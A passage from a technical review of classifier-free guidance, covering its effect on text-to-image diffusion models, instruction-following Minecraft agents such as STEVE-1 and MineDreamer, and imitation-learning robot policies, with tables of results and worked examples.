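In the 64×64 pixel models, heavy label dropout (removing the labels from a large share of training examples) weakened the effect of a given guidance weight, besides giving the worse results noted earlier. At s = 2, the model with 10% dropout had an FID of 12.6 and an Inception Score of 170, while the model with 50% dropout had 9.1 and 131. The second model's lower FID reflects its weaker response to guidance. Comparing the models at a similar Inception Score, about 131, is fairer. The model with 10% dropout reached that score at s = 1.6 with an FID of 7.2, the model with 20% at s = 1.7 with 7.7, and the model with 50% at s = 2 with 9.1.

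### Adherence to text prompts levels off

Users of text-to-image models usually set the weight much higher than these optima, at around 7.5 or 8.5. Pokle, Doucet and colleagues (2026) tested such weights in *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules*, using captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They used the CLIP score, the similarity between an image and its caption as computed by CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with captions. The table gives results for their smaller model, with 740 million parameters. They write the weight as ω = s − 1. In some runs they applied guidance only in the middle 80% of the sampling time.

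| Part of sampling with guidance | s | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.2742 | 27.65 |
| all | 8.5 | 0.3044 | 29.73 |
| middle 80% | 8.5 | 0.3018 | 23.97 |
| middle 80% | 11 | 0.3024 | 24.70 |
| middle 80% | 13.5 | 0.3032 | 25.57 |
| middle 80% | 16 | 0.3029 | 25.31 |

With guidance in the middle 80%, raising the guidance weight s from 1 to 8.5 adds 0.028 to the CLIP score, and nearly doubling it from there adds 0.001. A separate score that predicts human preferences shows much the same pattern. So adherence, as measured by CLIP, has largely levelled off at the weights people normally use.

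Pokle and colleagues' result is harder to interpret because their null condition was a list of faults, such as "blurry" and "poorly drawn", instead of an empty caption. A higher weight therefore pushed images away from those faults as well as towards the caption. The plateau may also be partly due to the metric, since one similarity number is a crude test of a detailed prompt. In *Dynamic Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance via Online Feedback*, Papalampidi, Wiles and colleagues (2025) used the Gecko score, which relies on a model that answers questions about the image. Their two-billion-parameter model scored 43.8 at a constant s = 7.5 and 47.0 with a schedule that changed the weight during sampling, so a constant weight in the usual range evidently left room for a closer match to the prompt.

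The effect of guidance on colour is less well documented. Ho and Salimans noticed saturated colours in their images at s = 4. In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (2024), Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues saw the same in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used text-to-image model. They also found that compositions drifted towards a few templates per prompt as the weight rose. Both teams judged colour by eye, so it is unclear how fast saturation grows with the weight.

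### Guidance only at middle noise levels

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues attribute most of the damage from guidance to the earliest, noisiest steps. They illustrate this using exact scores on one-dimensional data whose conditional distribution has two clusters. At s = 6, applying guidance at every noise level removed one cluster almost entirely. Switching guidance off at high noise levels restored it.

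The remedy is to raise the guidance weight only between two noise levels. Sampling starts above the upper limit with the plain conditional model (s = 1), switches to a higher weight when the noise falls to that limit, and returns to s = 1 below the lower limit. Outside this interval the sampler can skip the unconditional pass, which saves time.

Limiting guidance to 6 of the 32 steps improved a large model's FID on 512×512 ImageNet images from 1.81 to 1.40, and the best weight rose from 1.2 to 2.0. The gain came mainly from recall, while precision, an estimate of how many generated images resemble real ones, hardly changed. FID also became much less sensitive to the exact weight. These figures come from a search for the weight and interval limits that gave the lowest FID. The best settings depended on the metric, even for the same model and dataset. When a newer network replaced Inception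 in measuring the distance between real and generated images, the best weight became 2.9 and the best interval moved to higher noise levels.

For Stable Diffusion XL, the settings were chosen by eye, with a guidance weight of s = 16 in half of the steps. Raising the weight inside the interval sharpened details and mostly left the composition unchanged, although extreme weights still oversaturated the colours. Setting the interval's upper limit too low made the colours bland and the layouts cluttered.

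None of this measures whether the images still match their prompts, and the sweep by Pokle and colleagues suggests that the match weakens slightly. At s = 8.5, leaving out guidance in the first and last tenths of sampling lowered FID from 29.73 to 23.97 and the CLIP score from 0.3044 to 0.3018. Leaving it out for the first fifth lowered them further, to 19.65 and 0.2969. Ending guidance a tenth earlier made almost no difference to either. Guidance in the early steps therefore causes much of the harm to FID, but it also contributes to adherence. That makes sense if the early steps determine what kind of image will emerge, as they do in the two-class model of Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues. Interval guidance improves the trade-off between adherence and variety but doesn't remove it.

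### Noise on the condition

Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues (2023), in *CADS*, left the weight alone and corrupted the condition instead. The name stands for condition-annealed diffusion sampler. A network receives a caption or class label as a vector y. At each step, CADS replaces this vector with

√γ × y + k √(1 − γ) × n,

where n is fresh Gaussian noise and k sets its scale. Early in sampling γ is 0, so the network receives pure noise in place of the condition. Then γ rises in a straight line to 1, and for the last part of sampling the network receives the true condition. The sampler also rescales the corrupted vector towards the mean and spread of the original, which keeps the process stable.

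The noise carries no information about the prompt, so at first the sample can develop in many directions, and the condition affects it only later. On 256×256 ImageNet images at s = 5, recall rose from 0.32 to 0.62 and FID fell from 20.83 to 9.47. The Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct images generated for one condition, rose from 5.1 to 8.0, but precision fell from 0.92 to 0.82. The gains were smaller for Stable Diffusion at s = 9, where recall rose from 0.25 to 0.37 and the Vendi score from 4.8 to 6.4.

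Images generated with CADS still seem to match what was requested. A classifier recognised the requested ImageNet class in 96% of images, compared with 98% without CADS. For Stable Diffusion, the CLIP score was 0.31 with and without CADS, but this comparison is weak because rounding to two decimal places can hide a difference of almost 0.01, and guidance raised the score by only about 0.03 in the experiment by Pokle and colleagues.

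Sadat and colleagues also tried multiplying the weight itself by γ, so that it starts at 0 and rises to its full value. On the ImageNet model this brought recall to only 0.39, so the random changes to the condition evidently add variety that a lower weight does not. This test does not show how well interval guidance works, because that method lowers the weight only to s = 1 and therefore never ignores the condition. On one ImageNet model that both groups tested at 512×512, ordinary guidance gave an FID of 3.04, interval guidance 2.40 and CADS 2.31. Interval guidance and CADS both used a weight of 2.5.

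Variety can be lost for reasons other than a high weight. In one of their cases, a model trained on about 10,000 fashion photographs to draw a person in a given pose produced nearly identical pictures for each pose. Its Vendi score at s = 4 was 1.04, which means practically one distinct image, and its pictures varied little even at low weights. CADS raised the score to 2.3 without increasing the error in the pose.

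### Guidance learned during training

All these methods leave the network unchanged. Tang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance*, trained the network to produce guided predictions by itself. Their training loop still drops some conditions, but it changes the target. In place of the true noise ε, the conditional prediction has to match

ε + w × [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)].

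A slowly updated copy of the network computes the bracketed difference, which training treats as a constant. Sampling takes only one network pass per step.

The copy already produces partly guided predictions, so the effect compounds. Let f be the prediction on which training settles, e the plain conditional prediction and u the unconditional one. Then f = e + w(f − u), which rearranges to

f = u + (e − u) / (1 − w).

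The network has therefore learned guidance with s = 1 / (1 − w), for w below 1. For example, w = 0.5 corresponds to s = 2.

On 256×256 ImageNet images, the best model reached an FID of 1.34 and a recall of 0.65, at about twice the speed of ordinary guidance. The same architecture had an FID of 2.06 and a recall of 0.59 with ordinary guidance, and a recall of 0.67 without guidance. The best model therefore recovered most of the variety that guidance usually removes. The experiments used only class labels, so they don't show whether the method would still follow long captions closely.

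The trade-off still exists, but the developer now sets the balance during training. Tang and colleagues trained a small model at several guidance strengths, where 1 means no guidance. FID was 9.9 at 1.25, 7.2 at 1.5 and 9.7 at 2, while the Inception Score kept rising, from 176 to 189 and then 225. Surprisingly, recall did not fall. The network can instead take the strength as an extra input so that users can still choose it, but this worsened the small model's FID from 7.2 to 8.1.

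### A different weight for every prompt

A fixed schedule treats every prompt alike. Papalampidi and colleagues let the sampler choose its weight as it goes:

1. Run the network once with the prompt and once without it.
2. Combine the two predictions at each of several weights. For their two-billion-parameter model these were 1, 3, 7.5, 11 and 15.
3. Score the resulting noisy images with small evaluator networks, for instance one for the match with the prompt and one for realism.
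4. Keep the image with the best combined score and go on to the next step.

The combined score gives more influence to an evaluator when that evaluator's score is changing quickly. The evaluators work on the compressed representation in which the model generates images, so the search adds only about 1% to the computation. The search is greedy, so it never goes back to an earlier step to test whether a different weight would have led to a better final image.

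The chosen weights varied intuitively with the prompt. A pop-art Mona Lisa and a thin line drawn in sand were among the prompts with the lowest weights. Prompts that required legible writing or several animals doing different things had the highest. Images with writing needed strong guidance near the end of sampling, when letters become sharp. Prompts for a specific number of objects did better with weak guidance at the start, perhaps because strong guidance commits the image to a standard arrangement before the count is right.

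This conflicts with the finding of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues that guidance late in sampling is largely unnecessary. Papalampidi and colleagues asked people to compare images that Imagen 3, Google's text-to-image model, made with a given schedule and with the default settings. Interval guidance won only 27.9% of comparisons on general prompts and 19.6% on prompts for images containing writing. But they had carried the schedule over from their smaller model, and an interval tuned for Imagen 3 might have done much better. The result shows that an interval does not transfer safely from one model to another.

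Their adaptive method won 53.6% and 53.8% of comparisons on two general sets of prompts, 55.5% on writing and 54.1% on counting. These differences are statistically significant but small. If the default weight had been badly wrong for most prompts, raters would have preferred the adaptive images far more often.

They also tested how much of the benefit came from a good schedule and how much from adapting to each prompt. They averaged the chosen weights over all prompts and used that one schedule for every prompt. On the two-billion-parameter model, the averaged schedule scored 46.5 on Gecko, against 43.8 for the constant weight and, by their account, about 47 for the adaptive method. Its FID was 26.8, against 24.8 for the adaptive method. Most of the gain in adherence therefore came from varying the weight over time, while adapting it to each prompt mainly preserved image quality.

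Pokle and colleagues trained a small network to choose the weight from the time, the size of the conditional prediction, the size of the difference between the two predictions, and the angle between that difference and the current sample. They used adversarial training because the conditional model already minimises the ordinary prediction error, so training on that error would always give s = 1. The sampler takes a real image with noise added and performs one guided step towards a lower noise level. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the result from another real image with the lower amount of noise. The weight network learns to choose weights that make the two hard to distinguish. Its training objective also rewards a high CLIP score and penalises large weights.

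The learned weights varied a good deal from prompt to prompt, but the benefit was tiny. The smaller model's CLIP score was 0.3048, compared with 0.3044 for a constant s = 8.5, and its FID worsened from 29.7 to 31.3. For a model with about a billion parameters, the CLIP score rose from 0.3063 to 0.3068 and FID worsened from 31.1 to 31.7. The worse FID is awkward because the method is meant to make guided images statistically indistinguishable from real ones. Pokle and colleagues attribute it partly to the CLIP reward, yet the smaller model's FID was still 31.1 without that reward. They also argue that FID corresponds poorly to human taste at high weights. That may be right, but they used models of human preference rather than human raters. Researchers have also tried learned weights in text generation.

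The same guidance weight produces different adherence from one prompt or image to the next, because it multiplies a difference whose size depends on the prompt, the sample and the noise level. Weights are not comparable between models either. The weight with the best FID was 1.1 for one of Ho and Salimans's models and 1.3 for another, while text-to-image models commonly use weights of 7.5 or more.

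Setting a fairly high weight for every prompt achieves most of the available match with the text, because adherence levels off as the weight increases. However, images for prompts that needed less guidance become less varied or less natural, with almost no gain in adherence. One fixed weight therefore works reasonably well for raising average adherence across many prompts, but it cannot guarantee a particular level of adherence for any one of them.

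## Minecraft agents that ignored their instructions until guided

Minecraft players dig, gather materials and build in a landscape made of blocks, and thousands of hours of their play are online. A program can often count what a game-playing agent achieves. If someone tells a Minecraft agent to collect wood, the number of logs in its inventory is a direct, though imperfect, measure of whether it did.

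### A model of how people play

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a model to imitate the players in online Minecraft videos. The videos don't record which keys the players pressed, so the team hired people to play while software logged their keys and mouse movements. The team used just under 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a network that infers an action from the frames before and after it. This network labelled about 70,000 hours of online video. The main model, VPT, learned from the labelled video to predict each action from the frames up to that moment. VPT acts 20 times a second with the same mouse and keyboard controls as a human player.

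VPT fells trees, explores, swims and sometimes crafts simple items, but it takes no instructions. Baker and colleagues tried to change that by fine-tuning a version of VPT with video captions as an extra input. About 17,000 hours of the videos had captions, and the players in them sometimes say what they are about to do. The researchers then gave the model sentences such as "I'm going to collect seeds" and ran 1,000 five-minute episodes per sentence.

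The sentences had some effect. The agent gathered more seeds, wood or dirt when the text mentioned them, and travelled farther when the text was about exploring. But no sentence got it to pick flowers or hunt animals, and telling it to build a house made no visible difference. When it had the materials for a stone pickaxe and it was told to make a weaker wooden one, it often made the stone pickaxe anyway, as most players would at that point.

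Lifshitz and colleagues later wrote that the agent tended to ignore its instruction. That claim is somewhat stronger than the original finding that text could steer the agent, but too weakly to be useful in practice. The agent failed most clearly when the text asked for something players seldom do in that situation.

### Goals taken from the future

Captions don't reliably describe what players are doing, since players also talk about other things. Lifshitz and colleagues instead derived goals for their agent, STEVE-1, from the gameplay itself. They used MineCLIP, a network that others had trained to match Minecraft clips with their transcripts. It turns a clip of 16 frames, less than a second of play, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and clips of similar events get similar embeddings.

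1. Take a recording of gameplay and choose random moments in it, 15 to 200 frames apart.
2. Compute the embedding of the 16 frames that end at each chosen moment.
3. Use this embedding as the goal for all the frames since the previous chosen moment.
4. Remove the goal with probability 0.1.
5. Train VPT to predict the recorded actions from the frames so far and the goal, if there is one.

This technique, known as hindsight relabelling, treats whatever the player ended up doing as the player's goal. Every stretch of play then becomes an example of reaching a goal, and nobody has to write instructions for it. A small separate network converts a written instruction into an embedding like that of a matching video clip. The user can also skip this network and give the agent a clip as its goal.

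Even with these goals, the policy often behaved as VPT usually does, so the researchers applied guidance to the action logits. They used the formula given earlier for policies that choose from a list of actions.

### What a higher weight changed

Lifshitz and colleagues counted the logs and dirt that the agent collected at different guidance weights. Both counts peaked at around λ = 5 to 7 (s = 6 to 8) and fell at higher weights.

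Zhou, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran a similar sweep in *MineDreamer*. Their agent uses an image generator to draw what the player should see next, converts the drawing into a goal embedding, and repeats this every 25 frames. It did best at s = 7 to 9, and they settled on s = 7. The part of the agent that chooses actions uses STEVE-1's trained parameters, so this is not independent evidence for the best weight. It does suggest that the best range does not depend much on how the goals are produced.

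The table shows how many times more each agent achieved with a tuned weight than at s = 1.

| Measure | STEVE-1 | MineDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds collected | 23 | 32 |
| Logs collected | 15 | 5 |
| Dirt collected | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Distance travelled | 1.7 | 2 |

These multiples depend heavily on how much the unguided agent collects. Zhou and colleagues always started the wood task in a forest, and they note that the version of VPT underlying both agents looks for trees without being told to. An unguided agent will so collect some wood there, which may explain why guidance multiplied MineDreamer's log count by only 5. MineDreamer averaged 24.3 logs and 65.2 blocks of dirt at its chosen weight, so it must have collected about 5 logs and 9 blocks of dirt without guidance.

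Travel gained the least in both cases. Lifshitz and colleagues suspect that travelling is easy because VPT runs around and explores by default. If so, the goal hardly changes the action probabilities, so guidance has little to amplify.

Comparison with a network trained without goal dropout gives a fairer estimate of what guidance adds. That network cannot be guided because it has no usable unconditional prediction. In this comparison, which used video goals and a shorter training run, it slightly outperformed the network with dropout on a few measures when both ran at s = 1, so learning to act without a goal seems to reduce performance slightly. At s = 4, however, the network with dropout collected two to three times as many items as the one without it. Distance travelled was similar in all cases.

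That factor of two to three is much smaller than the multiples in the table, but the two results don't conflict, because the weight of 4 was below the best range and the training run was shorter. The paper's claim that guidance improves performance "by orders of magnitude" is too strong, since even the largest gain for STEVE-1, in seeds, is only slightly more than one order of magnitude.

### Why the best weight is so high

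These weights are far above the 1.1 and 1.3 that gave Ho and Salimans's image models their best FID, partly because FID penalises a loss of variety, while a count of logs does not fall if the agent always collects them in the same way. The usual text-to-image weight of about 7.5, which people choose mainly to make images match the text, is within STEVE-1's best range.

VPT's training probably matters too. The model learned from 70,000 hours of play without any goals, and Lifshitz and colleagues then added goals with about 1% more computation. The goal may therefore have changed most action probabilities only slightly, so that a large multiplier was needed to override the behavior VPT had already learned.

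Small changes in probability can also have large effects over many steps. Breaking one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, according to Baker and colleagues. Suppose that a policy facing a tree attacks with probability 0.8 without a goal and 0.9 with the goal of collecting wood, and that the steps are independent. At s = 1, the chance of 60 attacks in a row is 0.2%. Guidance at s = 4 raises the probability of each attack to 0.990 and the chance of breaking the log to 56%. At s = 7, the figures are 0.999 and 95%.

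This calculation exaggerates the effect, because real steps are not independent. After a few attacks, the recent frames show a player chopping a tree, and a network trained on human play will predict more chopping with or without a goal. So guidance should matter most when the agent could plausibly start doing something else.

The drop at very high weights is harder to explain. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to excessive guidance disrupting the agent's knowledge of its environment. This could happen in the same way that the guided robot at the junction came to brake too rarely. Walking to the next tree or climbing out of a hole is useful for almost any goal, so a particular goal does little to make these actions more likely. Raising the weight would then shift probability from them to actions more specific to the goal. Checking this would require examining the agents' mistakes at high weights.

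Not all policies that pick from a list use high weights. Żołna and colleagues used only s = 1.5 for their simulated robot arm. That agent's action network learned from scratch on recordings with instructions, so it had not previously learned to act without them. They tested no other weight above 1, so nobody knows whether 1.5 was close to the best value. Their experiments also included the video game Atari Pong, but it has no instructions and they masked out the text input, so guidance had nothing to amplify.

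### From item counts to obedience

An agent may collect more dirt because it follows the instruction more closely or because it has become better at digging. To separate these explanations, Lifshitz and colleagues gave STEVE-1 various goals and counted the same items each time, using s = 7 for text and s = 8 for video clips. The agent gathered much more of an item when the goal was to collect it than when the goal was unrelated, and with unrelated goals it gathered less than VPT did with no goal. A general improvement in skill would have raised the count whatever the goal, so the goal must have changed what the agent did.

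The comparison used only ten episodes per goal and only high weights, so it does not show how much of the selectivity came from guidance. Repeating it at s = 1 would show that. Greater skill is unlikely to explain the gain for dirt in the sweep, because breaking a block of dirt means holding down the mouse button for about 25 frames, which VPT could already do. Collecting wood also requires finding trees and attacking for longer, so greater skill may explain more of that gain.

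The wording of the instruction also made a large difference. The table gives the average amount of dirt for five text prompts, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Prompt | Dirt collected |
|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 (−0.2 to 1.6) |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 (0.9 to 4.5) |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 (2.8 to 5.0) |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 (5.7 to 12.7) |
| a string of five phrases, including "get dirt", "dig hole" and "gather a ton of dirt" | 26.7 (19.9 to 33.5) |

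Most of the range from 0.7 to 26.7 comes from differences in the task rather than the wording. An agent that is breaking flowers or collecting seeds should collect little dirt, so the low numbers for those prompts are a sign of obedience. Only the last two prompts are both requests for dirt, and the longer one nearly tripled the amount collected. But the longer prompt specifies "a ton of dirt", while a single block would satisfy "get dirt". Strictly speaking, an agent that returns with 9 blocks is no less obedient than one that returns with 27, and one can't tell from a count of items whether the agent understood how much the user wanted.

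Lifshitz and colleagues also compared 11 tasks by measuring how close each episode came to a goal's embedding. Because MineCLIP had supplied the goals, an agent could score well by exploiting MineCLIP's mistakes, so they watched the videos and judged success themselves. In eight of the 11 tasks, the agent succeeded most often when it had the matching goal. The exceptions involved closely related activities, such as breaking leaves and breaking wood.

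Some of STEVE-1's mistakes come from following the goal embedding rather than the user's intention. After seeing a clip of someone punching a cow, it may run up to the nearest animal of any kind and punch it. When a clip showed a player hitting a block without breaking it, the agent avoided breaking blocks. The researchers addressed this by choosing clips from slightly later in the recording for the network that converts text into goals. A higher guidance weight would not have helped, because it amplifies the network's existing response to the goal.

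Zhou and colleagues also found that MineDreamer's performance depends heavily on the imagined picture it uses as a goal. When the agent kept its first picture for the whole episode instead of updating it, the dirt count fell from 65.2 to 53.5 and the log count from 24.3 to 18.7. Replacing the picture with random noise reduced the counts to 10.9 for dirt and 2.7 for logs.

STEVE-1 has a different limitation on longer tasks. It almost never succeeded when its only goal was to build a tower or make wooden planks, both of which require gathering materials first. When Lifshitz and colleagues gave it the gathering goal and then switched to the final one, it built a tower in 50% of trials and made planks in 70%. In training, its goals were at most 200 frames (ten seconds) ahead. A higher guidance weight cannot supply the intermediate steps to a distant goal if the network has not learned to associate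 them with that goal.

Neither team measured how varied the behaviour was. Two agents that each collected 20 blocks of dirt may have dug one pit or wandered across a whole plain, and the spread between episodes partly reflects differences between the game worlds. A better test would run each weight many times from the same starting point and compare the routes. The result is hard to predict because a moderate weight can also increase variety, as it did for the robot at the junction.

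### Other ways to overcome a habit

Guidance also helped SIMA, an agent that learned to follow language instructions in many 3D games and simulated environments. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) compared the full agent with the same agent at s = 1 and with an agent without language, in three research environments. SIMA performed noticeably worse at s = 1, but still significantly better than the agent without language. So SIMA responded to instructions even without guidance, and guidance strengthened that response.

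Another approach is to change the training data so that the instruction matters more. *Lumine* (2025), which describes an agent for 3D open-world games, reports a problem much like VPT's. Its base model readily interacted with nearby objects and enemies but struggled to stop what it was doing and, for example, go to a particular place. The developers trained a classifier to recognise 38 kinds of activity, used it to find moments when players switched between them, and built 200 hours of instruction data around those moments. Recent frames predict the next action poorly at these points, so the instruction becomes much more useful.

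Lifshitz and colleagues had done something similar on a smaller scale. About a quarter of their training frames came from VPT models playing the game, and the software occasionally switched models or turned the player to face another way. This added more sudden changes of task, which they expected to make the agent easier to steer. STEVE-1's results therefore reflect both guidance and training data that already encouraged attention to the goal.

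More recent projects have tried to make hindsight labels more precise. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) has a language model read a segment of play from Crafter, a simpler game resembling Minecraft, and list the instructions the player completed, excluding any about moving or exploring. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) has a model describe only what is visible in a Minecraft clip, then rewrite each observation as a command a coach could have given just beforehand. For longer tasks, *AceAction-5M* (2026) labels recordings with an overall goal, the stages towards it and the individual skills, so an agent can also learn when to move from one stage to the next. Such labels could give guidance a more accurate goal to amplify, or make the unguided policy more responsive and so reduce the need for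 a high weight.

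## Imitating human players: when guidance picks the rare action

The Minecraft agents received the recent frames in both passes, so guidance amplified only the effect of the goal. In *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2023) dropped the observation itself from one pass. Their policies had no instructions to follow, because the aim was to reproduce the full range of what people do in a given situation. Guidance made some unusual behaviour more likely, although one might expect it to favour typical behaviour at some cost in variety. At high weights, the policy mostly failed.

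### Three tasks

The simplest task imitates an arcade claw machine. The policy takes an overhead picture of toys, chooses a point, and succeeds if the point lies inside a toy. A program generated the 20,000 training examples, each pairing one of seven pictures with a random successful point.

The second task takes place in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm can do seven things, such as opening the microwave, moving the kettle or turning on the bottom burner. The data are 566 recordings of people controlling the arm through a virtual-reality system. Each person did four of these things in a prescribed order, and the recordings contain 25 different sequences. At each step, the policy receives 30 numbers describing the objects and the arm's joints, and outputs nine joint commands.

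The third task used 45,000 pairs of observations and actions from one highly skilled player of the shooting game Counter-Strike. Pearce and colleagues report no guidance results for this game, so the evidence about guidance comes from the claw machine and kitchen tasks.

They trained the unconditional model for the kitchen by replacing the observation with zeros in 10% of examples. That model predicts what people do averaged over every moment in the recordings, without information about where the arm is or what it is holding.

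### What happened in the kitchen

Pearce and colleagues ran the kitchen policy at w = 0, 1, 4 and 8 (s = 1, 2, 5 and 9). They counted the episodes in which it completed four tasks and noted which task it did first. Each row for the policy averages three training runs with 100 episodes each.

| s | Four tasks completed | Microwave first | Kettle first | Bottom burner first | Other or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
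| 1 | 63% | 62.3% | 29.7% | 7.3% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 61% | 57.3% | 30.0% | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 45% | 52.7% | 28.3% | 17.0% | 2.0% |
| 9 | 8% | 24.0% | 26.7% | 24.7% | 25.6% |
| People | 98% | 58.3% | 31.6% | 10.1% | 0.0% |

(The paper's guidance table gives 63% for people too, but its other tables give 98%, so the lower figure is evidently a slip.)

Guidance did little harm at s = 2. The two-point drop in completion could easily be chance, and the policy's first choices were slightly closer to people's than at s = 1. Guidance did more harm at s = 5 and s = 9, where the policy started with the bottom burner far more often than people do. At s = 9 the policy chose the three usual first tasks about equally often, so guidance increased the variety of first choices, whereas in image generation it usually reduces variety.

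### Why distinctive actions win

Pearce and colleagues explain this through the implicit classifier. When the condition is the observation o, guidance favours actions a with a high p(o | a). These actions make it easiest to guess what the person was looking at, but they may not be the ones people usually take. In the plots for the claw-machine task, the policy's choices shift towards points specific to one picture.

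They illustrate the point with a walk through a small grid. The walker always goes straight on from the first and third squares. At the second, it goes straight on with probability 0.9 and turns right with probability 0.1. A right turn can therefore only have happened at the second square, while a step straight ahead has a probability of only 0.31 of having happened there. Right turns make up 1 in 30 of all actions but 1 in 10 at the second square, a ratio of 3. For going straight on, the ratio is 0.93. With these ratios in the guidance formula, the walker turns right at the second square 26% of the time at s = 2, 54% at s = 3 and 92% at s = 5.

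Written another way, the guided probability of an action is proportional to

p(a | o)^s / p(a)^(s−1).

The ratio increases with how common an action is in this situation (the numerator) and decreases with how common it is everywhere (the denominator). A very rare action can have a denominator so small that the ratio is high even though the numerator is also small.

Suppose a player in a shooting game can move, shoot or throw a grenade. Over the whole game, the probabilities of these actions are 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001. When an enemy is in view, they are 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02. Compared with the whole game, moving is then 0.56 times as likely, shooting is 4.8 times as likely and throwing a grenade is 20 times as likely.

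| s | Move | Shoot | Throw grenade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

At s = 3, the chance of throwing a grenade rises from 2% to 41%, and the chance of moving, which the player does half the time, falls almost to zero. The increase for grenades depends on the player throwing them more often with an enemy in view than at other times. If grenades were equally rare in both cases, the ratio would be 1 and guidance would make them even rarer.

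The result is also sensitive to small errors in the estimated probabilities. If the network put the overall probability of a grenade at 0.002 instead of 0.001, the guided probability at s = 3 would be 15%, and if it put it at 0.0005, 74%. Training does little to correct such errors because they barely change the average prediction error and rare actions have few examples. An action with a probability of 0.001 would occur about 45 times in a dataset the size of the Counter-Strike one.

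Whether 41% is a good result depends on what the user wants. If the condition were the instruction "use a grenade", the plain conditional model would follow it only 2% of the time, and the increase would be the reason to use guidance. Instructions are often useful because they ask for something people seldom do. Imitation aims to match the conditional distribution, so with an accurate model any weight other than 1 makes the imitation worse.

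### Rare choices do not explain every failure

The explanation fits the shift towards the burner better than the fall in completion. One person in ten turned on the burner first, which is a legitimate choice. At s = 9, however, a quarter of the episodes began with some other task or accomplished nothing, which no person did. The explanation fits even the shift towards the burner only if the opening movement towards it is especially rare in the rest of the recordings, which the experiment did not measure.

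The arm may also have failed because small errors built up. An episode lasts 280 steps, and if guidance makes each movement slightly odd, the arm can soon reach positions absent from the recordings, where the network predicts poorly. Joint commands are continuous, so guidance can also exaggerate them. Suppose the speeds people choose for a joint at one moment have a tenth of the variance of that joint's speeds over the whole dataset. For Gaussian distributions, the average of the tilted distribution at s = 9 is then about 10% farther from the dataset's average than the average of people's choices at that moment, and an arm that overshoots by 10% can miss a handle.

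Pearce and colleagues got better results by making typical actions more likely without using an unconditional model. One method, Diffusion-X, runs extra denoising steps at the lowest noise level, which moves the action towards a more probable one. The other, Diffusion-KDE, draws 100 actions and takes the one with the highest estimated density. With the network design used for the guidance test, but without guidance, Diffusion-X raised completion from 68% to 77% and Diffusion-KDE raised it to 79%. But Diffusion-KDE matched the mix of task sequences in the recordings less well than ordinary sampling did.

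The shooting example shows why such methods avoid the problem. Cubing the three conditional probabilities and renormalising them gives 53% for moving, 47% for shooting and almost nothing for grenades. Guidance would give the same probabilities if the unconditional policy used all three actions equally often, because the denominator would then be the same for each.

### Later tests with the observation dropped

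Two later experiments broadly agree with the kitchen result. In *Frequency-Guided Action Diffusion via Sub-Frequency Manifold Traversal*, Wang (2026) added this kind of guidance to a robot policy that takes a 3D point cloud of the scene as input. Success fell on eight of 13 simulated manipulation tasks, stayed the same on one and rose on four. Average success fell from 52.9% to 48.1% on the six tasks with an ordinary gripper, but barely changed on the seven with a robotic hand, from 55.9% to 55.1%. The four gains were all below 3 percentage points, small compared with the variation between training runs. Wang cites the explanation by Pearce and colleagues but tested only success rates, so the experiment replicates the drop in performance but doesn't confirm its cause.

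*Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026), which studies learning from flawed robot data, also reports a negative result. It tested a range of guidance weights in the hope that an unconditional model would help, since corrupted observations cannot affect it, but found no improvement at any weight.

Results differ for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards instead of recordings. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control*, guided such agents on the observed state. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right, an agent trained for 100,000 steps scored 338 at s = 1 and 459 at s = 20, out of a possible 500. This agrees with the formula, because balancing a pole takes pushes in both directions, so the unconditional policy probably uses the two actions about equally. In that case, guidance makes a half-trained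 agent more likely to take the action it already favors.

Agents with continuous actions tolerated much less guidance. When Qi and colleagues trained them by dropping the state in 10% of updates, most did best between s = 1 and s = 1.05. Training with s = 1.1 and no dropout widened the useful range. With this second method, a simulated two-legged walker scored 2,296 at s = 1, 3,509 at s = 1.2 and 2,254 at s = 1.5, although scores varied widely between runs. Dropping the observation is therefore not always harmful, at least when the aim is to earn reward by any behaviour.

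### Keeping the scene and dropping the goal

Pearce and colleagues limited their warning to guidance on observations, and noted that others had found guidance useful for enforcing rewards, skills and constraints. When guidance drops only the goal, both passes still receive the observation. An action that suits the scene whatever the goal, such as keeping a firm grip on a held object, is then about equally probable in both, so the ratio of its two probabilities is near 1. If one pass lacks the observation, the ratio also reflects how unusual the scene's ordinary actions are in other scenes. Dropping only the goal also makes the unconditional model more useful. Reuss, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Goal-Conditioned Imitation Learning using Score-based Diffusion Policies*, train one network to act with or without a goal, and without one it still receives the observation and can act sensibly.

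This distinction probably explains part of why the Minecraft agents benefited from guidance, but it can't be the full explanation. If "enemy in view" becomes a goal in the grenade example and both policies see the same scene, the arithmetic is unchanged, and guidance toward that goal can still raise a strange action from 2% to 41%. *Habilis-β* (2026), which presents a VLA that drops only the instruction, reports that strong guidance can make the model's motion overly aggressive. It rescales the guided output to the size of the conditional one, which limits the size of the movement but doesn't change its direction.

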